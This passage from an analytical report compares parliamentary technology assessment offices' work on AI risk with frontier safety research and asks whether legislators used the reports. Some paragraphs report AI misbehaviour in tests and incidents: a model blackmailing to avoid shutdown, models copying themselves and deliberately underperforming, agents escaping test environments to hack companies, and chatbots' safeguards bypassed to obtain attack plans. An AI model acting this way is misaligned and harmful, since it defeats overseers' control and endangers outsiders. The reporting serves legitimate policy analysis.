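Someone's motives are a good reason to check their argument, but they don't prove it wrong. The description also doesn't fit everyone who gave a warning. The rapporteurs named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but later presented him as a moderate with a more scientific position. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told them that AI would probably cause his death. They classed him with the techno-pessimists, but the evidence he showed them was a projection of computing power up to 2032, which has nothing to do with transhumanism.

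Bengio told the rapporteurs he was agnostic about AGI. The moderates argue that no one in 2017 foresaw what ChatGPT could do in 2024, so no one can be sure what comes next, and that the consequences of AGI would be so great that governments should prepare. The rapporteurs objected that this still assumes an existential risk. But a government only needs to think a disaster is possible to prepare for it, and the rapporteurs accepted that this one was possible.

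The rapporteurs seemed to prefer the view of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, whom they called a techno-optimist. LeCun saw no long-term obstacle to AGI but thought language models were a poor route to it, since they lacked common sense, did not understand the physical world, and could not carry out complex plans or act on their own. The rapporteurs thought his view suited realistic politics better because it directs attention to tangible problems. But his argument is about when AGI might arrive, so a government that accepted it would still have to decide what to do if AGI came.

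### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 some of the offices have written more about how existing AI systems behave, which has led them to discuss loss of control without debating AGI. One example is the blackmail test in the GAO's 2025 Spotlight on agents. Häggström had predicted in STOA's collection that a machine would resist being shut down. The blackmail occurred only in a test, but it gives legislators a more concrete example to discuss than the paper clip thought experiment.

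In 2026, the GAO presented the option of certifying autonomous AI before it is used for consequential tasks. This option addresses cybersecurity, not extinction, but someone worried about either could support it.

OPECST had doubted that AGI was near partly because progress might level off. By April 2026 Sabatou had given up that argument, but he and Narassiguin still called the models' reasoning an illusion.

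POST plans to address the subject most directly, in a forthcoming briefing on the future of AI that will cover both AGI and loss of control. Because POST does not draw conclusions, members will have to judge for themselves how likely both are.

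## How do their findings compare with research on frontier AI risk?

Researchers who study frontier AI have written far more than the parliamentary offices about severe risks, especially biological weapons and loss of control. The two groups mostly agree on the risks they both cover, such as cyberattacks. They also report the same obstacles: companies withhold information, and no one can fully explain how the models produce their outputs.

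### The safety reports and the AI Security Institute

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments that had attended started a series of reviews of research on advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in January 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) followed in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out between them, beginning with the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) in October 2025. Yoshua Bengio, whom OPECST's rapporteurs regarded as a moderate, chairs the series.

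More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read early drafts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on the full text, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups, but the writers had the final say. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States. The writers summarise existing research and, like POST, make no recommendations. The offices had already heard from at least two of the informal reviewers, Miles Brundage, who wrote an essay for STOA, and Siméon Campos, who spoke to OPECST's rapporteurs.

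The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. The institute used sets of questions, long practical tasks and simulated environments for agents. It also had experts try to get round the models' safeguards, and studied how much AI helps people with a task. The report gives overall trends and does not compare companies, so legislators can't use it to work out whose models are safest.

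These sources are not independent of each other. The UK government commissioned the 2026 safety report and the institute provides its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

### Two pairs of reports

The GAO published its assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects three months after the first safety report, so both teams could draw on nearly the same research. The GAO's cybersecurity assessment of November 2026 includes an attack from that June, whereas Bengio and colleagues used only evidence from before December 2025 in the later safety report.

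| Risk | *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | GAO, April 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | GAO, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Covered, using experiments and companies' own tests | Not named in the summary, which mentions malicious behaviour in general | Covered; companies' tests could not rule out that models help novices | Outside its subject |
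| Cyberattacks | Covered, using tests of models and reports of real use | One of five highlighted risks | Covered, using a hacking competition and companies' reports of attacks | Its main subject, using literature, interviews, an expert meeting and industry reports |
| Loss of control | Covered, using laboratory tests and theory; experts disagree | Not in the summary | Covered, using laboratory tests; not yet possible, but relevant abilities are improving | Not one of its questions, though one option would restrict autonomous AI |
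| Labour | Covered, using economic research | A reason for the study, but not a highlighted risk | Covered; no overall effect on employment yet, some signs of less demand for early-career workers | Only the skills of cybersecurity staff |
| Bias and privacy | Covered, using published research | Two of the five highlighted risks | Left out deliberately | Privacy only, based on experts' views |
| Environmental effects | Covered, using published estimates | Covered at length, using published estimates | Left out deliberately | Outside its subject |
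| Proposed response | None recommended; describes testing, safeguards and monitoring | Options: the status quo, better reporting, innovation, existing frameworks or shared standards | None recommended; describes layers of safeguards and ways to help society recover from harm | 16 options, some of them restrictive |

The reports of early 2025 differ mainly in how they treat biological weapons and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* described experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access did. The GAO had reported six months before its April assessment that companies tested for such dangers, but the assessment's summary refers only to "the enabling of malicious behavior".

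The safety report also recorded a basic disagreement among experts. Some thought that risks such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought that general-purpose AI could seriously endanger the public within a few years. A legislator can use that information, for example by asking each side what evidence would change its mind.

The 2026 reports agree that attackers already use AI in real cyberattacks, but not on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Bengio and colleagues thought this was uncertain, and the GAO gave no verdict. Experts in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expected attackers to gain more in the near term, because AI speeds up attacks and makes software flaws easier to exploit.

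The National Academies and the GAO both found that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's hacking abilities. The AI Security Institute had published its own measurements, though, rating cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. It found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every eight months or faster. At that rate, the length would more than quadruple (2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4) in the 17 months the GAO spent on its April 2025 assessment. These are one institute's private tests, but they give a good idea of how quickly an assessment can go out of date.

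The institute also reported results on the risks missing from the GAO's 2025 summary. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much practical obstacles still hold people back.

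On loss of control, the institute ran simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. The models' success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform in a test when told to. The institute had no evidence that models attempted either spontaneously.

The offices covered some harms that the safety researchers did not. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and left the broader concerns to bodies such as a new UN scientific panel. Their report therefore omits the problems with job-seeker scores and police face searches that TAB and the GAO documented.

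### Why the offices wrote less about severe risks

The offices may not have written more because no one asked them to. The Bundestag's research committee wanted one of TAB's studies to cover arms control, and TAB discussed nuclear stability in it. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the GAO tested chatbots undercover because Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or the economy.

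But Senators Markey and Peters did ask about extinction, and the GAO's 2025 summary doesn't mention it. The cybersecurity assessment doesn't fit this explanation well either, since probably no member formally requested it. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* page lists the GAO's four questions. None is about an AI system that attacks someone without instructions, and the GAO itself probably chose to leave that out.

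The offices may instead have wanted firmer evidence than research on severe risks could provide. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also used forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. This explanation fits STOA's 2019 briefing and the German Enquete commission, both of which set distant risks aside. Better evidence also arrived after most of the offices' reports were out. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the institute's figures as hard numbers for a debate full of speculation.

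However, the offices did not consistently apply a high standard of evidence. The GAO reported a forecast of data centres' electricity use, and TAB assessed weapons that it thought did not yet exist. OPECST's rapporteurs played down the risk of extinction as unscientific, but one of them compared millennials' attention spans with a goldfish's. The offices seem to have accepted weaker evidence for familiar risks, such as an arms race or a shortage of electricity.

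Lack of access to models explains why the offices have hardly any measurements, but it explains less than it first appears to. Even the UK's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US government reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute, then dropped the request by October 2026 (Linford, 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*). Until December 2025 the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so POST and the GAO could hardly have cited them (AI Security Institute, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

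But the safety reports summarise published research, and an office doesn't need a model to do that. It doesn't always need a company's permission to run a test, either. In spring 2026, for its undercover study, the GAO obtained a plan for a conventional attack from each of four public chatbots in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the GAO got round them with common techniques. It then confirmed with experts and its own research that the plans were viable.

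The GAO ran only one test on each chatbot, so it can't say how often such attempts would succeed. It also found that the chatbots provided no new information, but assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. FedScoop reported that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests, and that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. Even so, the GAO could have run a test like this much earlier. Access would matter more for testing models that companies use internally and have not released.

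The need for agreement across parties is the weakest of the four explanations. If this explanation were right, the offices whose members vote on reports would have avoided the subject and the others would have covered it. The Enquete commission fits this pattern, since it had to negotiate its text and gave human-level AI little attention. But OPECST's members also vote, and their 2024 report has about a dozen pages on AGI and extinction, while the GAO, which needs no votes, left extinction out.

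The safety reports did not need their reviewers' consent, which must have made them easier to write. They dealt with disagreement by describing it. Parliamentary offices can do the same, and POST routinely does.

### Were the offices right to keep to documented harm?

There is a good case that the offices were right to concentrate on present problems. In a 2007 article on nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical attention is scarce and that people who debate remote possibilities start to treat them as if they were already on their way, so present problems get less attention than they need. The GAO's work on facial recognition supports this argument because it led some agencies to change their rules, which a report on superintelligence would not have done.

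Some findings from safety researchers also support the offices' caution. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control. They also warned that if governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work.

The International AI Safety Report warns that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm, a problem it calls the "evidence dilemma". Technology assessment has long faced a similar problem. In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are still hard to predict, and that by the time the effects are clear, change has become difficult and expensive. The GAO's definition of a technology assessment includes indirect and delayed effects, which no one can document in advance, so an assessment that covers only documented harm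 is incomplete.

Events in 2026 weakened the case for waiting. In July, agents OpenAI was using internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. In September, a UN-backed scientific panel also raised the incident, amid concern about a potential loss of control, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

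The attack doesn't appear to have been a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that people have no clear way to regain control. But it showed that agents can break out of a company's test environment and harm outsiders, which many legislators would have considered speculative when the GAO published its assessment in April 2025.

The US government had already begun to intervene over other dangers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Members of Congress could use a short GAO Spotlight on malicious use to judge these decisions, but the GAO's two fuller reports on AI-assisted attacks did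 not come out until November.

The offices were probably right not to predict a catastrophe, but they could have covered the risk without predicting anything. They could have explained in a few pages what experts disagree about and which test results would be a warning sign, without taking much away from their other work.

Such a briefing would have been useful to British members of parliament on November 30, 2026. The day before, the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham then told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees, that humans must always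 keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues had given part of the institute's warning that February, when they used the same phrase, "significant limitations", about technical safeguards. POST could have told members about this in a rapid response at any time in the following nine months, but it had still not published its briefing on the future of AI by late November.

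## Did legislators use the reports, and how can use be measured?

Legislators asked for many of these reports, held hearings on them and sometimes praised them in public. It is much harder to find a bill or law that would have been different without them, partly because most measures of use count things that are easier to track, such as footnotes or invitations to testify.

### Three kinds of use

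People who study how politicians use research usually distinguish three kinds of use. (The American scholar Carol Weiss listed seven in a well-known 1979 article, but most later writers have made do with fewer.)

Legislators make *instrumental* use of a report when they rely on it for a specific decision. In the clearest example involving AI, the European Parliament copied the list of tasks for a possible AI agency in its 2019 resolution from a draft STOA study.

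*Conceptual* use changes how someone understands a problem without settling what to do about it. Alexandre Sabatou opened the first session of OPECST's April 2026 hearing on AI with two forecasts he had heard while preparing the 2024 report. According to the transcript, *Où va l'IA* (2026), Yann LeCun had expected progress to slow, while Yoshua Bengio had thought AGI might arrive very soon. Sabatou used this disagreement to ask the new witnesses whether progress would level off. The earlier work helped him ask a better question, but he had co-written the report, so the example doesn't show that it reached anyone else.

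The third kind of use is when legislators cite a report to support a position they already hold. In April 2025, Senator Markey said the GAO's report on generative AI "confirms what we have known to be true", and his office used the same statement to promote his bill from February 2024 (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

The poor reputation of this third kind of use is partly undeserved. A senator who is right still has to persuade colleagues, and a report from a nonpartisan office helps. But if the senator would have ignored a report with the opposite findings, the actual report affected their argument but not their opinion.

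In the 1980s the political scientist David Whiteman studied how congressional committees used reports from the old Office of Technology Assessment. He distinguished between using analysis to form a position, to work out its details, and to defend it. The same report can serve all three purposes in different offices, or in one office at different times.

### Citations

The simplest measure is how often bills, debates and committee reports cite an office's work. Anyone can check the count, but it gives little information about what the office's work contributed.

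After a series of hearings in 2018, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee published a paper on AI policy, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly 2018). The first of its more than 60 footnotes cites the GAO's assessment from that March as a "see also", after the White House report from which the paper took its description of narrow AI. A citation count would record this as one use of the GAO's assessment, although the footnoted sentence would have been the same without it.

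Hurd and Kelly also discuss job losses and racial bias in criminal justice, which the GAO had covered, but they cite other sources for these, including the consultancy McKinsey and the news organisation ProPublica. Their staff had read several expert reports while preparing the paper, so the GAO's report might have helped them decide which problems to cover. A citation count would miss any such influence, so it can both overstate and understate how much a single document used a report.

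Databases of policy citations, such as Overton, do this counting on a large scale. Overton collects documents from governments, parliaments and think tanks and extracts their references. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Alexander Furnas and colleagues used such data to compare congressional committees. They found that documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees.

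These databases have a particular problem with technology assessment because the offices write policy documents themselves. If a POSTnote cites an academic paper, a database may record that the paper reached policymakers, even if no member of parliament opened the POSTnote. The databases also can't record conversations, confidential briefings or memos from assistants, which make up much of the advice in a parliament.

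### Testimony and requests for more work

An invitation to testify is better evidence that legislators know about a report than a footnote is. In May 2023 the GAO's chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, presented the accountability framework to the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The senators who attended had a summary of the framework's practices in front of them.

But the testimony also covered the government's shortage of people with digital skills. The GAO reported that one agency had more than 2,000 open positions for such people. It also described a possible academy to train them. A senator who remembered only the shortage would have made good use of the hearing without using the framework.

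When legislators ask an office for further work, they evidently expect its answers to matter. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a long bill on AI standards and research. It would require the GAO to report within a year on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI. The GAO would give examples of federal laws on energy and infrastructure that "unduly burden" AI systems, and could recommend ways to speed up innovation.

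The sponsors apparently trust the GAO, but they decided in advance what kind of problem it should look for. They did not ask in that section which laws protect people from AI, or whether there are too few. A request like this can be the first step in using a report to support a position already held.

The senators also asked for an evaluation of the government's progress in adopting AI. The GAO had published an audit covering much of that subject seven months earlier. The senators may have found the audit useful and wanted an update, or they may not have known about it.

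### Why the implementation rate leaves out assessments

The GAO's best-known measure of its own success is the share of its recommendations that have been implemented after four years, which gives agencies time to act. In recent years this share has generally been between 70 and 80 percent. By early 2025, 45 percent of the recommendations from STAA's audits had been implemented, but that figure includes recent recommendations, so the two rates are not comparable.

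This calculation excludes policy options. Suppose the GAO makes 100 recommendations in a year, agencies implement 75 of them, and the GAO publishes a technology assessment with 16 policy options that same year. The rate is 75 percent whether Congress turns all 16 options into law or nobody in Congress reads the assessment.

The GAO couldn't easily fix this by tracking options as well, because options are addressed to no one in particular and some require no action. Two of the six options in the April 2025 report on generative AI were to keep the status quo, so a third of the options would have counted as implemented even if Congress, the agencies and the companies had all ignored the report.

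The rate also shows only whether federal agencies followed the GAO's recommendations, and agencies have to explain themselves to the GAO in a way that senators do not. The high rate for the facial recognition audits is good evidence that the audits changed how agencies work, but not that legislators used them. The GAO does track its "matters for congressional consideration", which are the nearest equivalent for legislators, but its technology assessments usually contain none.

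### What surveys, interviews and experiments add

Researchers can also ask legislators and their staff. This is the only good way to learn about conceptual use, since a person's better understanding of a subject may not show up in any document. But people forget where they learned things, and few politicians will admit that they look for evidence only after making up their minds. Busy members also tend not to answer, as EPTA's Austrian office found in 2023.

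POST and University College London published the main study of research use at Westminster in 2017. Caroline Kenny and colleagues used surveys, interviews and observation of members and staff at work. They found that people in Parliament cared a great deal about whether research was credible, but also about whether it was relevant, clear and available when they needed it. These preferences suit POST's short format well, but POST was studying demand for its own kind of product, and the study predates all its main AI briefings.

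Experiments can account for the possibility that offices that use research differ from those that don't. In a study published in 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 100 congressional offices either to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. Offices in the programme later rated research as more valuable for understanding issues, and they used more of it in the bills they introduced. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the offices' earlier interests explain the difference. However, an office that had only learned to mention research in its bills would also have scored higher.

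None of these studies is about AI, and the academic studies of how members of the European Parliament talk about AI did not measure the members' use of STOA's work.

A parliamentary office could start to measure the use of its reports itself. POST, for instance, could send its next AI briefing to a random half of members' offices two weeks before the rest, then compare the questions the two groups ask during those weeks. POST would learn more from this than from counting downloads, though some members might object to the delay, and two weeks is too short to see an effect on laws.

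### A test of influence

Until someone does such experiments, the best approach is to examine individual cases. It is reasonable to conclude that a report influenced a bill or law if four things are true:

1. The report came out, or at least circulated as a draft, before the text.
2. A legislator who worked on the text had the report.
3. The text changed in the direction of the report.
4. No other source explains the change equally well.

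The last condition is the hardest to meet, because good ideas about AI usually have several sources. The test is also strict enough to be slightly unfair to the offices. A report may persuade a committee to drop a bad idea and leave nothing to compare, or it may help a legislator see why something matters without supplying any of the wording.

Senator Markey's bills on AI's environmental effects are the best case for applying the test to the GAO's work on generative AI, because there are versions from before and after its April 2025 report.

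The earlier version is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024). Markey introduced it on February 1, 2024, nearly 15 months before the GAO's report, so the report can't have influenced it. The bill would have required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study AI's environmental effects and NIST to develop a voluntary system for reporting them. Markey was already concerned about AI in June 2023, when he and Senator Peters wrote in their request to the GAO, quoted by FedScoop, that generative AI carried "a broad range of serious harms".

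Markey's bill could even have influenced the GAO's assessment. The GAO was still working on the assessment when Markey, who had asked for it, introduced his bill, and one of its eventual policy options was to improve data and reporting. The GAO's staff may have taken the idea from him, though it is obvious enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

The second version came out on June 9, 2026, more than 13 months after the report. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require every operator of an AI data centre with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts to report to the EPA each year on its energy and water use, pollution, noise and electronic waste. If a report were more than six months late, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán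 Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the 2024 bill had no size threshold or penalties and gave the EPA two years for its study instead of one.

The GAO's report came before the change in the bill's text, and Markey certainly had the report. Two details of the 2026 bill also fit the GAO's analysis fairly well. The GAO had warned that companies might want to keep their figures private. Under the bill, operators would send their figures to the EPA, which would leave confidential commercial information out of what it publishes. The GAO had also warned that generative AI is hard to separate from other computing. Operators would report on whole data centres, so no one would have to work out how much of the electricity went to generative AI.

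But the drafters did not need the GAO for either idea. American freedom of information law already exempts trade secrets, and the bill refers to that exemption. Data centres are also the obvious thing to regulate, since they are what nearby residents complain about.

The main change, from voluntary to compulsory reporting, went further than any of the GAO's examples. A reader could still have concluded from the report that voluntary disclosure was failing, which would count as conceptual influence, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

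Other explanations have better support. None of the 14 findings that open the bill cites the GAO. They cite the Department of Energy twice and the "Energy Information Agency" (presumably the Energy Information Administration) once. Three of them are about electricity prices, including an increase of as much as 13 percent for households during 2025. In its press release, Senator Markey's office (2026) listed nine groups that endorsed the bill, including Public Citizen and the Union of Concerned Scientists. It also listed a roundtable Markey had held on data centres and three letters he had sent to regulators since July 2025. It did not mention the GAO's report, although the senator had asked for it.

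Anyone who wanted a model for compulsory reporting could also have looked to the EU, which since 2024 has required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use. The politics had also changed by the time of Markey's bill, and people were already angry about electricity bills. That anger was later behind a House bill intended to make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, which passed 417 to 3 in September 2026 but then stalled in the Senate.

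The GAO's report therefore does not meet the last condition. It probably helped Markey say what he already believed with more authority, and it may have strengthened his view that companies would not report voluntarily. Neither version of the bill has become law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast expects its Energy and Commerce Committee to debate compulsory reporting. If the committee holds hearings, there will be more evidence of whether legislators used the report.

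### The accountability framework in Congress

The GAO's accountability framework looks like a more promising case of legislative use. It contains practices that a legislator could copy into a bill, and the GAO addressed it to someone in Congress when it published it in June 2021. Senator Peters chaired the committee that heard Ariga present the framework in May 2023. In June 2024, Peters and a Republican, Thom Tillis, introduced a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI.

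The bill has much in common with the framework. It would require agencies to assess the risks of an AI system, test it before use, monitor it afterwards and get documentation from the supplier. But the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' explanation of the bill, *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), does not cite the framework to explain why the law is needed. It relies on the consultancy Deloitte, several news articles and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

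The committee, citing EPIC, argued that agencies lack technical capacity and therefore buy systems from companies without understanding how those systems reach decisions. Ariga had told the same committee much the same thing 19 months earlier, when he listed agencies' need for technical expertise, their limited understanding of how AI makes decisions, and their limited access to information about commercial systems. The staff may have learned this from the GAO and cited EPIC because it had a good quotation, or they may equally have forgotten the testimony. Counting citations would attribute the point to EPIC in both cases.

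The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), as Peters introduced it, would let an agency suspend an AI system if the supplier did not comply with the latest version of NIST's framework. The GAO's framework could have influenced the bill indirectly, because Mayo, a GAO scientist, emailed NIST's drafters about it in 2021.

A more likely source is a memo that the White House budget office issued in March 2024, less than three months before the bill. It required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and it required the larger agencies to set up AI governance boards. Peters's bill would have put a very similar structure into law. The framework's practices on governance and monitoring are more general and don't match the bill's design as closely.

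The committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. It would have given the GAO several tasks, including an annual report on whether agencies were classifying their uses of AI correctly. In this case, senators seem to have valued the GAO more for checking how agencies applied their rules than for helping them decide what the rules should be. The executive branch has used the framework more directly. For example, the Defense Department included the framework's four principles in an AI strategy.

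### The United Kingdom

Anyone can search Hansard, the official record of UK parliamentary debates, to see how often members mention POST by name. Reliable counts for its AI briefings are hard to find, and any count would underestimate their use, because members often repeat a fact in a debate without naming the source. Members may also get POST's material from House of Commons Library briefings that cite it, or from a POST adviser's private answer.

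In 2014, universities submitted thousands of case studies to a national assessment of research to show how their work had affected the world outside academia. About a fifth mentioned Parliament. That suggests contact between researchers and Parliament is common, but the universities had a strong motive to exaggerate because the results helped to determine their funding. The case studies are also better evidence about academics than about POST.

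Matching later amendments to a report's contents is a poor way to measure POST's influence, because its POSTnotes describe what many different groups want without recommending any of it. Almost any amendment on AI that a member later proposed would match something in the January 2024 policy briefing, so a match would be very weak evidence that the briefing influenced the member.

Publication dates can sometimes rule out a report's influence on a bill. In November 2023, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. POST's explainer came out three weeks later and its policy briefing in January 2024, so neither can have inspired the bill, though they might have helped other peers debate it. Holmes introduced much the same bill again in 2025.

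### Germany

The Bundestag's research committee used TAB's paper on ChatGPT more visibly than most legislators have used any report on AI. It received the paper in April 2023 and held a public session with experts within a week, so members clearly wanted the information and had it in time.

It is much less clear what the committee could do with the paper. The committee had asked for a special focus on education, but in Germany the states, not the federal parliament, run the schools. The main rules for companies like OpenAI were being negotiated in Brussels. The committee's use of the paper therefore had to be mostly conceptual. Searching federal laws for the paper's effects would probably turn up nothing, but that would be a poor test of whether it was useful.

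The proposals of the Bundestag's Enquete commission are easier to track, because it made many recommendations and published them together in October 2020. Several of the measures it recommended were later introduced, at least in part. In each case below, however, someone else had the idea before the commission did.

| What the commission wanted | What happened later | Who had already proposed or decided it |
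|---|---|---|
| An update to co-determination for AI | A 2021 law made it easier for works councils to bring in an expert when they assess AI | The government's AI strategy of November 2018 promised to protect employees' say over AI |
| Far more resources for AI research | In December 2020 the government raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion | The governing parties agreed on the extra money in June 2020, as part of a pandemic recovery package |
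| An international ban on lethal autonomous weapons | The governing parties' 2021 coalition agreement supported one | The 2018 coalition agreement had also done so |
| Labels for chatbots | The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI | The European Commission's expert group asked for this in 2019 |

The commission may have had effects that the table doesn't show. It published summaries of its project groups' findings before the final report, and the politicians on it could take what they had learned to their parties and later vote on the works council law. An Enquete commission may well have more influence through its members than through a long report that few people read. But this influence is very hard to separate from what the parties would have done anyway, particularly when the governing parties already had a policy.

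To settle this, someone would have to systematically list all the recommendations, find out what became of each, and check who had proposed it earlier. Schröder's comparison of the commission's report with trade union positions is the closest to such a study so far, but it doesn't show how far the government agreed with the commission.

### France

British ministers are expected to reply to select committee reports. French ministers have no such general duty towards OPECST, so there is often no official record of which recommendations the government accepted or rejected. Researchers have to infer OPECST's influence from what the government did.

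The 2017 report has the more plausible claim to have been used. In March 2018 the French government announced an AI strategy based on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy. Villani had become one of OPECST's leaders the previous summer, so he was well placed to know de Ganay and Gillot's work. Both reports called for more public research, more attention to ethics and more women in the field. But Villani also consulted hundreds of other people, and hardly anyone writing about AI policy at the time would have opposed these aims.

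Most of the recommendations in OPECST's November 2024 report cannot be credited with the policies that resemble them, because those decisions came first. Sabatou and colleagues wanted someone senior to lead AI policy, but France had already appointed a junior minister for AI and digital affairs that September. They also wanted the UN to take charge of global AI governance. The UN set up a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI in August 2025, but its members had agreed to do so two months before the report. The result also falls well short of the single organisation the rapporteurs wanted.

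There is better evidence that people outside parliament read the report. At the April 2026 hearing, Jean Ponce called its summary very well done, though he disputed one of its claims. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, a senior manager at Inria, said that he had read the report and that it was right to stress the risk of depending on foreign technology. He added that finding alternatives to ever larger amounts of data and computing power was one way to reduce that dependence. He may have thought so before he read the report, but he is better placed than most of its readers to act on it, because Inria coordinates the research and higher education part of France's national AI strategy.
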